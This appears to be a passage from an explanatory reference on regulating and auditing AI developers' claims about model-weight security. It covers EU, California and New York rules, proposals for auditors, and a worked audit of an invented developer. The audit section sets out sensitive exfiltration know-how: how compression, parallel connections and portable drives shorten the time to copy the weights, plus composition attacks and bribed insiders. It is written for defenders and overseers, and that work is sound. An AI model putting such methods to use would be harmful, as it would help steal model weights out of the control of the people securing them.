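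Sources describe the legal force of the requests differently, partly because the documents were titled "Simple request for information". For certain AI systems, a company doesn't have to answer a "simple" request, though it can be fined for a misleading reply. Article 91, which covers models, has no separate category of simple requests. Companies "shall supply" the information, and Article 101 allows a fine if they don't. The requests to model providers were therefore binding if the Commission sent them under Article 91, as Mondaq reports. Euractiv says the Commission would send a second request before fining a company that ignored the first. Article 101 doesn't mention this step, so the second request may be the Commission's intended practice rather than a limit on its power.

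The Commission has since increased the pressure. In September, a spokesperson said it was high time providers got their most advanced models under control, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). The Commission was also building its own secure environments to test models without relying on the companies' accounts. Virkkunen said the requests had come with guidance on how outside evaluations should work. The AI Office also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing, according to Mätzler. Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026), published on 12 October, and Mätzler's article of 2 December mention no fines over the replies.

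The Act's confidentiality rules protect trade secrets in what companies submit. This makes it easier for a company to admit a serious weakness, but customers won't know whether the AI Office found the answers convincing. The Commission could publish how many of the ten companies gave complete answers and how many it asked to make improvements, without naming any or describing their defences.

### California and New York

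California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to publish and follow a framework. The framework must describe how the company secures "unreleased model weights" against unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders or outsiders. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework uses the same phrase, so the phrase's unclear scope may come from the law.

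SB 53 requires companies to address the subject of security, but it doesn't set a security level or stop them from making vague promises. As with SolarWinds' security statement, a precise claim carries more legal risk than a vague one. Companies may redact details to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as possible and keep the unredacted text for five years.

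The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about a company's compliance with its framework. An honest and reasonable mistake is a defence. This protects a security team that overlooked a hidden copy of the weights, but probably not executives who had received a report about the copy and then claimed that all copies were secured.

Developers must report critical safety incidents to California within 15 days, but the theft of weights counts under the main definition only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model just to study it, the developer might have no duty to report the theft, even one it had detected. The EU Code's five-day rule applies even if no one is hurt.

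New York's RAISE Act follows SB 53 closely but gives companies 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

| Rules | What the company discloses | Who checks | Is weight security covered? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
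| EU AI Act and Code | Frameworks, model reports and incidents, mostly in confidence | The AI Office or experts it appoints | Yes, "adequate" protection, with listed controls for signatories | 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | A public framework; incidents to the state | No required auditor; the attorney general can sue | Yes, for unreleased weights | $1 million per violation |
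| New York RAISE Act | A public framework; incidents to the state | A state office; the attorney general can sue | Yes, for unreleased weights | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The size of the penalty matters if a company compares it with the cost of better security. Suppose a missing control would cost 50 million dollars or euros to install. If the only cost of leaving it out were a single $1 million penalty, paying would be cheaper even if the state were certain to find out. With a possible fine of €600 million, the expected fine exceeds the cost of the control once the chance of being fined passes about 8 per cent (50 ÷ 600). This overstates the difference, since the Commission would rarely impose the maximum, California could count several violations, and companies have other reasons to prevent theft.

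### Bringing in auditors

An earlier version of SB 53 would have required annual independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement. A 2025 version of another California bill, SB 813, would have let the state approve private organisations to certify AI developers, and given certified companies some protection from lawsuits. The risks these organisations would have had to address included the exfiltration, or copying out, of models. A developer that lost its certificate would also have lost the legal protection, which is a stronger incentive than losing a badge for its website. But the certifiers would have competed for clients, which can encourage leniency.

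In its 2025 form, California's AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and follow rules on independence, and would let the public report misconduct by auditors. The bill wouldn't require any developer to have the security of its model weights audited, so it would be most useful alongside a law that did.

Illinois' SB 315 provides for such audits every year from 2028. How much they reveal about weight security will depend on whether auditors only check that a company followed its own framework or judge whether the framework would stop a capable thief. The first check is easier, but a company with a weak framework could pass it.

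In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI also agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026). The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court, so a company that misled its auditor would face no penalty under it. An auditor could still uncover a false statement that broke SB 53.

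### Lawsuits and inquiries

California sued OpenAI in November 2026. A complaint contains only one side's allegations, so the suit is not in itself evidence that OpenAI's security statements were false. To prove they were, the state would need to identify a particular statement and show from internal records that it was materially misleading when OpenAI made it. Under SB 53, OpenAI could respond that it made the statement honestly and reasonably.

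The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against companies that deceive consumers, is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. An official confirmed the inquiry in September, according to *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (Reuters, 2026). It began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, according to *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (Axios, 2026). An inquiry is weaker evidence than a lawsuit because the agency hasn't yet accused anyone, but it could still produce useful evidence if investigators compare the companies' public claims with their access records.

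### Employees as a check on false reports

Regulators usually need a reason to doubt a report before they investigate it, and employees are often the only people who can supply one.

SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report a violation of the law or a substantial danger from catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates. These protections cover only employees whose jobs involve assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A storage administrator who found an unprotected copy of the weights might not qualify, and neither would a cloud provider's technician. Other California laws protect employees who report suspected legal violations, but the administrator would have to work out which law applied before deciding whether to report.

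Mätzler reports that the AI Office has a whistleblower tool, as well as separate channels for complaints and for businesses that build on AI models. These let the office compare a company's formal reply with what its staff or customers say. A report could also alert the office to records it didn't know to request.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025, covers security more directly. It would protect people who report security failures that could let a foreign entity acquire advanced AI, including by theft. Unlike the False Claims Act, neither this bill nor SB 53 gives whistleblowers a share of the penalty. Rewards would help people who risk losing valuable company equity, but they could also encourage weak or premature claims, and a regulator with few security specialists would have to investigate each one.

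Whistleblowers can't replace regular checks. They report what they happen to see, and a company may have no employee who both understands a weakness and is willing to report it. Employees also need a safe way to report a weakness, because a public post about an unprotected backup could lead a thief to it before the company secures it.

### RAND's four options

Mitch and colleagues set out four ways the United States could govern the security of frontier AI. They rated each on how much security it would achieve, how likely companies would be to comply, and how little extra work it would give them.

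| Option | Who would run it | How it would check | Security | Compliance | Burden on companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards the government enforces | A new institute in the Commerce Department, created by Congress | Approval of security plans, inspections, audits and government attack tests | High | High | Heavy |
| Authorisation to sell to the government | An AI extension of FedRAMP | Third-party assessors and regular scans | Medium | Medium | Medium |
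| Certification by the industry | A consortium | Third-party assessors, committee review and a public register | Medium-low | Medium-low | Light |
| Self-regulation with government help | Each company | No common check | Low | Low | Light |

Only the enforced standards would cover every high-risk developer, including those that didn't want to take part. Companies would register their models, assess themselves and submit a security plan. The government would then inspect them, followed by continuing audits and quarterly risk reports. It could fine a company, publicise its failures or suspend its operations. Suspension might be too severe for minor failures, so RAND also includes correction plans and graduated penalties.

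A purchasing rule would be easier to introduce because the government can set conditions for its own suppliers without Congress passing a new law. But a developer that didn't need government customers could ignore the rule, and a stricter rule would give more developers a reason to ignore it. An industry consortium might also need lenient standards to attract members, though its members would understand the technology and might take more care over rules they had helped write.

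The fourth option could still improve security. The government could warn companies about foreign attackers, help write standards, and give them access to its penetration testers and staff-vetting programmes. A private company can't easily find out whether a job candidate works for a foreign intelligence service, so help with vetting could do more to protect model weights than another questionnaire. But this option wouldn't give outsiders any new way to check what a company says about its security.

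Existing rules combine parts of these options. The EU has the legal authority and large fines of the first option, but doesn't approve security plans or routinely inspect companies. SB 53 enforces whatever each company writes in its own framework. The White House accord is closest to the fourth option, but adds an outside auditor.

Mitch and colleagues think the choice should depend mainly on how dangerous frontier AI could become and how much security companies would provide without regulation. Expecting a stolen model to cause a catastrophe is a good reason to accept a heavy regulatory burden. If the expected losses are mainly commercial, governments could reasonably leave more to the companies, which would bear most of those losses.

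### Cost, speed and staff

Mitch and colleagues warn that strict rules could slow innovation, keep small firms out and weaken US companies against foreign competitors. The burden on small firms is the easiest to avoid, because a law can apply only to companies above a revenue or capability threshold, as SB 53 does. But a revenue threshold could exempt a small company that trained a dangerous model, and a thief would care more about the model than about the company's revenue. A law would address both problems if it used capability to decide who must comply and provided public money to help small companies pay for assessments.

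The objection about speed is harder to answer, because legislators may take years to pass a rule, while a company can move its weights to a new cluster in days. Mitch and colleagues suggest combining some fixed controls with required outcomes, such as resisting a particular class of attacker. The outcomes can stay in the law while a technical body updates the controls. This gives the regulator more discretion, so companies would need a way to challenge its decisions without delaying urgent repairs.

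A regulator also needs people. Apollo's project at OpenAI uses six people for four months, or 24 person-months. If a security inspection took the same effort, annual inspections of the ten companies that received the EU's security questions would require 240 person-months a year, the work of 20 full-time specialists. That isn't a large agency, but qualified people are scarce. Virkkunen said that evaluating these models requires a very high level of expertise and enough time.

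Private assessors would come from the same small pool, and the regulator would still need staff who could tell a good assessment from a bad one. To save effort, the regulator could inspect only the most critical controls at every company and request information about the rest.

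## The evidence needed to verify one weight-security claim

A regulator that can demand an AI company's security records still has to know which records would show whether a particular claim is true. The example below uses invented figures for an invented developer that says "criminal groups and ordinary employees cannot copy this model's weights".

### Making the claim precise

No test can confirm that something "cannot" happen, and the claim has no dates. The developer and the auditor should agree on a testable version of the claim before the audit begins, since either could otherwise adjust its meaning to suit the results. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar practice from science called pre-registration, in which researchers write down their questions, measures and criteria for success in advance.

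A testable version of the claim might be "From 1 January to 30 June, neither a criminal group of ten experienced professionals with $1 million nor an employee without access to systems that process the weights was likely to be able to copy the weights, and we found no sign that anyone did." The criminal group matches RAND's third class of attacker, and the employee matches Anthropic's definition of a basic insider.

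This version still leaves a gap between the two groups. Criminals could bribe an engineer who has access, or steal that engineer's login. Most readers would say a criminal group had copied the weights in either case, so the auditor should test both, even though the claim doesn't cover the same engineer acting alone. The claim also needs to define "copy", which here means taking enough of the weights, compressed or not, to run a working model. The developer should state that this doesn't include training an imitation on the model's answers.

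### Finding every copy and everyone who can reach it

The auditor starts with the developer's list of copies and then looks for others. Cloud bills, backup catalogues, contracts with hosting partners and records of which machines loaded the model can reveal a copy the security team forgot. A scan for very large files can find old checkpoints. Searching for an exact match is quicker but misses compressed or split copies. Brundage and colleagues mention other versions that an audit of the main product would miss, including models adapted for one customer and weights the developer has moved to a customer's own data centre.

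Suppose the developer lists 12 locations where the weights are stored and the auditor finds 14. One of the extra copies is a backup with the same protection as the original. The other is an old checkpoint in a research folder that 300 employees can open. That folder makes the claim false, however good the controls are everywhere else. If the developer closes off access to the folder on 10 March, it can make the claim only from that date. The auditor must also find out who opened the folder earlier, because a copy taken in February would still work in June.

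The list of who has access to the weights should include anyone who could give themselves access, such as administrators of the permission system, engineers who can change the approval code, holders of backup keys and the cloud provider's technicians. It should also include programs, because a training job or an AI coding agent may be able to read the weights, and an employee who can't open them directly might be able to do so through the agent.

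### Matching accesses with approvals

The auditor next compares the storage system's records with the approvals. Suppose people opened the weights 4,000 times. Of these accesses, 3,991 had approval from two people, six used an emergency override, and three had no approval. The developer can explain the six overrides but not the other three accesses. A faulty clock or a thief could have caused them, so the auditor should report them as unresolved rather than just report a success rate of 99.9 per cent.

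The auditor should also look for approvals without a matching access. One or two probably mean that an engineer changed plans, but a large number suggests that the storage log is incomplete. The auditor can test whether it is complete by opening a harmless file in every location, through every known route, and checking that each attempt appears in the log.

Programs need a different comparison because a public-facing service may read the weights thousands of times a day without separate approval for each read. The auditor instead checks who started each program, who approved its code and whether it is still running the approved version.

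### Testing the controls

The attack tests can follow Anthropic's ASL-3 report, which covers six kinds of attack: compromising employees' devices, attacking suppliers, physical intrusion or coercion, breaking into cloud systems, expanding limited access, and moving data out. The invented developer's testers should try at least one attack of each kind.

The testing teams should also start from different positions. One could begin on the public internet, another with an ordinary employee's laptop and login, and a third with the stolen login of an engineer who is allowed to request the weights. Two-person approval should stop someone using the stolen login, but the testers need to check whether a tired colleague would approve a plausible request late at night. All the teams can aim for the kind of dummy file described earlier.

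If the team with the ordinary laptop gets the file out, the claim is false. If every team fails, the result supports the claim against attackers with that much skill and time. The draft SL5 standard (Thiergart et al.) includes tests of whether data can be smuggled out, but lets each organisation decide how often to run them. The auditor should therefore ask when the last test took place and what the results were.

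### Searching for past intrusions

Attack tests examine only the current defences, but the claim covers the previous six months, so investigators also have to search old records for signs of a break-in, such as a login from an unfamiliar device, a new administrator account, a gap in the logs, an opened decoy file or a steady flow of data to an unknown address. This search could well find something. Brundage and colleagues report that thieves have taken AI research from at least two frontier companies, and think there have probably been many similar cases that aren't publicly known.

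The search can go back only as far as the records do. If the developer deletes its network logs after 90 days, investigators who start in early July will have no network logs from before early April, and the auditor should shorten the period the conclusion covers. Ideally, the search would include records from well before January, because someone who broke in the previous November could have copied the weights at any time since.

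### How much time a bandwidth limit buys

Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes and the developer, like Anthropic, limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. If the limit is 10 megabits a second, a full copy takes

(2 × 10^12 bytes × 8 bits) / (10 × 10^6 bits per second) = 1,600,000 seconds ≈ 18.5 days

That seems like plenty of time to catch a thief, but it depends on assumptions that the auditor has to check.

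| The thief's method | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Sends all 2 terabytes through one 10-megabit limit | 18.5 days |
| Stores each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 | 4.6 days |
| Needs only a tenth of the data, as RAND advises designers to assume | 44 hours |
| Sends that tenth through 20 connections, each with its own 10-megabit limit | 2.2 hours |
| Copies that tenth to a portable drive at one gigabyte a second | Under 4 minutes |

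Compression usually makes a model somewhat worse, so the auditor could ask engineers to compress this one until it stops being useful. The size of the smallest useful version gives a better estimate than the original size, though better compression methods could make this estimate outdated.

The auditor also needs to know whether the limit applies to the whole environment or to each connection, and who can change it. An intruder who controls the software couldn't raise a physical limit like the one in the draft SL5 standard. If the developer uses encrypted drives for larger transfers, as the draft requires, it needs to record who approved each drive, where it went and who holds the key.

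The auditor must also check that someone responds to alarms. Suppose a thief starts copying the weights at 6 p.m. on Friday and an alarm goes off within an hour, but nobody reads it until 9 a.m. on Monday. The thief has then had 63 hours to finish a 44-hour copy. The auditor should set off the alarm one weekend without warning and measure the time until data stops leaving.

A thief using a tenth of the permitted rate could take the compressed copy in 18.5 days and might not set off an alarm, because the theft would add little to normal traffic. Over the six months, the limit would allow about 19.5 terabytes out, nearly ten full copies. To prevent the theft of even the compressed copy without relying on detection, the developer would have to lower the limit to about 100 kilobits a second.

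Such a low limit could suit a small research environment but not a popular chatbot. At roughly four bytes per token, 100 kilobits a second carries about 3,000 tokens each second, compared with about 300,000 at 10 megabits. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that need to leave. They suggest sending less, for example by removing a model's written reasoning before its answer leaves the protected area. A developer that needs a higher limit should also add up the data sent to each destination over weeks, since a daily total could look normal throughout a slow theft.

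### The conclusion and when it lapses

If the remaining tests go well, the auditor might report that the specified attackers probably could not have copied the weights between 10 March and 30 June, that it found no sign of copying, and that three accesses remain unexplained. At AAL-2, the auditor would still be assuming that nobody at the company was actively deceiving it.

The conclusion should lapse if the conditions behind it change, but Brundage and colleagues note that the field has not agreed on how large a change must be for this to happen. The developer and the auditor therefore need to list the changes that matter for this claim. The list would include a copy in a new location, a higher bandwidth limit, new approval software, an AI agent with wider permissions, any evidence of an intrusion and a smaller version of the model. If the developer built a 200-gigabyte version to save money,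 a thief could take it in 44 hours without compressing it.

Changes outside the company can also invalidate the conclusion. Someone might publish a flaw in the storage software, or new AI tools might let a group with $1 million carry out attacks that used to require a state's resources.

Software can check continuously for changed settings, while a new training run or an incident should prompt a new review. Brundage and colleagues suggest a thorough assessment once or twice a year for things that change more slowly, such as governance and the general state of security.

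### What technical proof can add

Much of this evidence comes from the developer's own systems, and a dishonest administrator could alter it. Three technologies make that harder.

A tamper-evident log links each entry to the one before it with a fingerprint, a short number calculated from the new entry and the previous fingerprint. If someone later deletes the record of an access, the fingerprints after it no longer match. The developer could recalculate them all, so it also sends the latest fingerprint to an outsider, for example every hour. It can then rewrite at most the last hour of entries without being caught.

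Attestation produces a signed record of what software a machine started. A security component calculates a fingerprint of each piece of software before it runs, then signs the results with a key that the manufacturer built into the hardware. The auditor compares these fingerprints with those of the approved software. Anthropic's signed code changes, by contrast, can show who submitted a change but not which version a server ran.

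Confidential computing keeps the weights encrypted in a machine's memory and decrypts them only inside a protected area that the machine's administrator can't read. The developer can withhold the decryption key until attestation shows that the machine is running approved software. This would help against a cloud technician with an administrator's login.

| Technology | What it can prove | What the auditor must still trust | How ready it is |
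|---|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident log | Nobody changed an entry after an outsider received the fingerprint | The system recorded every access correctly in the first place | Usable now on individual systems; Brundage and colleagues thought company-wide use might be possible in late 2027 with early investment |
| Attestation | A genuine chip started with the approved software | The manufacturer's keys, and the approved software itself | Established on ordinary servers; incomplete on AI chips |
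| Confidential computing | Combined with attestation, the weights were in a protected area closed to the administrator | The chip's design, the software inside the area and the building's physical security | On sale, but current AI chips fall short of the draft SL5 standard |

Approved software can still leak the weights. Thiergart and colleagues warn of composition attacks, in which an intruder combines individually permitted operations into a sequence that sends data out. To prevent this, the chip could check the order of operations or run only fixed combinations that engineers have tested together. Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, uses the first approach. Unlike NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, it also does not rely on the host computer's processor.

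Commercial chips lack protection against physical attacks. This matters most when defending against states, but a criminal group could also exploit it by bribing a technician. The draft SL5 standard calls for companies to test a sample of chips before accepting them, to confirm that the chips keep the host out of protected memory and reject unsigned code. An auditor could watch those tests.

All three technologies cover only the machines where the developer has installed them. The old checkpoint in the research folder would have left no signed record and perhaps no log entry, so the auditor would still have had to search for it.

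### Disclosing the result without helping a thief

In the arrangement described earlier, the board and in some cases a regulator receive the full report, and the public gets a summary. Brundage and colleagues would also have the auditor confirm that the summary is fair. This matters because a summary can be accurate in every sentence and still leave out the worst finding.

The public summary could state that three accesses remain unexplained and give a date for an update. The board and the regulator would also learn which systems were involved, when the accesses happened and what the developer plans to do. Account names, raw logs and alarm thresholds could stay on the developer's premises, where a few auditors and the regulator's inspectors could read them.

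The bandwidth limit can be disclosed in a similar way. The developer could say that copying the weights at the fastest realistic speed would take at least ten times as long as the developer's slowest response in unannounced tests. Readers would learn whether the alarm is fast enough without the developer revealing the limit, the size of the model or the threshold to a thief. The auditor would need to confirm the calculation, including the assumption about compression.

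While a serious weakness remains unfixed, the summary can disclose that it exists and give a deadline for publishing more. It should also state the assurance level and list anything the auditor couldn't examine, including where the developer refused access. If the auditor and developer disagree about a redaction, Brundage and colleagues suggest arbitration, so that the developer wouldn't decide alone what counts as sensitive.

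### Keeping assessors from becoming a route for theft

A thief could use an assessor's login, laptop or notes. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, rates how much each kind of third-party access contributes to risks such as theft, stolen logins and accidental exposure. It draws on the views of 39 experts, and Google supported the project.

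They rate permission to read a model's internals as high risk for theft, because someone who can read the weights may be able to copy them. They rate permission to only query the model as medium risk, because its answers can help someone train an imitation. Access to the computers that run the model is also medium risk for theft, but high risk for stolen logins and for access that continues after it should have ended.

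The ratings are expert judgements, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative, and some of the threats are hypothetical. The researchers also had model testers in mind, whose needs differ from a security auditor's. To check the invented claim, an auditor would need access records, settings and network plans, but could use a dummy file instead of the weights, which removes the most direct route to theft. However, the auditor would end up with a list of the developer's weaknesses, which could help a thief more than a login would.

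Letting outsiders work on the developer's systems is safer than sending them files, as past leaks show. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full weights soon appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. Hurel and colleagues blame human and technical errors and inadequate protection. They recommend environments that block exports, hardware security keys, logins that expire automatically, and a check of the assessor's security before it gets access.

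If one assessor works for several developers, a single breach could also expose all of them. In 2025 thieves stole access tokens belonging to Drift, a chatbot that many companies had connected to their Salesforce accounts, and used them to take large amounts of customer data. Separate accounts and devices for each developer would limit the damage from a similar theft. Brundage and colleagues also suggest dividing an audit among people who each examine a different part, so that no single assessor has the full list of weaknesses.

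Some protections conflict with good auditing. Hurel and colleagues recommend logging and reviewing assessors' sessions, but the logs could reveal the tests to the developer unless an independent party keeps them, as suggested earlier for the European Commission's evaluations. They also recommend contracts that require assessors to destroy data, while Brundage and colleagues want enough documentation for another auditor to repeat the work. The evidence could stay in sealed storage at the developer's site, with the auditor keeping only a digital fingerprint of it that would reveal later changes.

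### Facts a public security statement should contain

The following list of facts is this reference's own synthesis, and each item names its source. No law or standard requires exactly these facts.

- The model, copies and dates that the statement covers, and what it leaves out. Brundage and colleagues ask auditors to report their scope and explain any exclusions.
- The attackers it covers, their resources, and any employees it excludes. RAND's attacker classes describe the resources, and Anthropic names the groups it includes and excludes.
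- The number of people and programs that can reach the weights. The EU's Code of Practice calls for a register of every device and location that holds a copy, which gives a company a place to start counting.
- The number of accesses, missing approvals and emergency overrides. Anthropic describes its approval rule and admits that its controls have exceptions, but its ASL-3 report gives no counts.
- How long the fastest realistic copy would take, as a multiple of the response time in unannounced tests. This builds on the bandwidth limits and tests in the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues.
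- Who checked the claim, who paid them, the assurance level, and any access the developer refused. These come from the proposals by Brundage and colleagues on independence and reporting.
- Unresolved findings, with a date for the next update. Brundage and colleagues want reports to include the auditor's reservations and recommended repairs.
- Which kinds of outside organisation had access to the weights or the systems around them, and whether that access has ended. Hurel and colleagues identify lingering access as a risk.
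- The date the conclusion expires and the changes that would end it sooner, as Brundage and colleagues propose for certificates.
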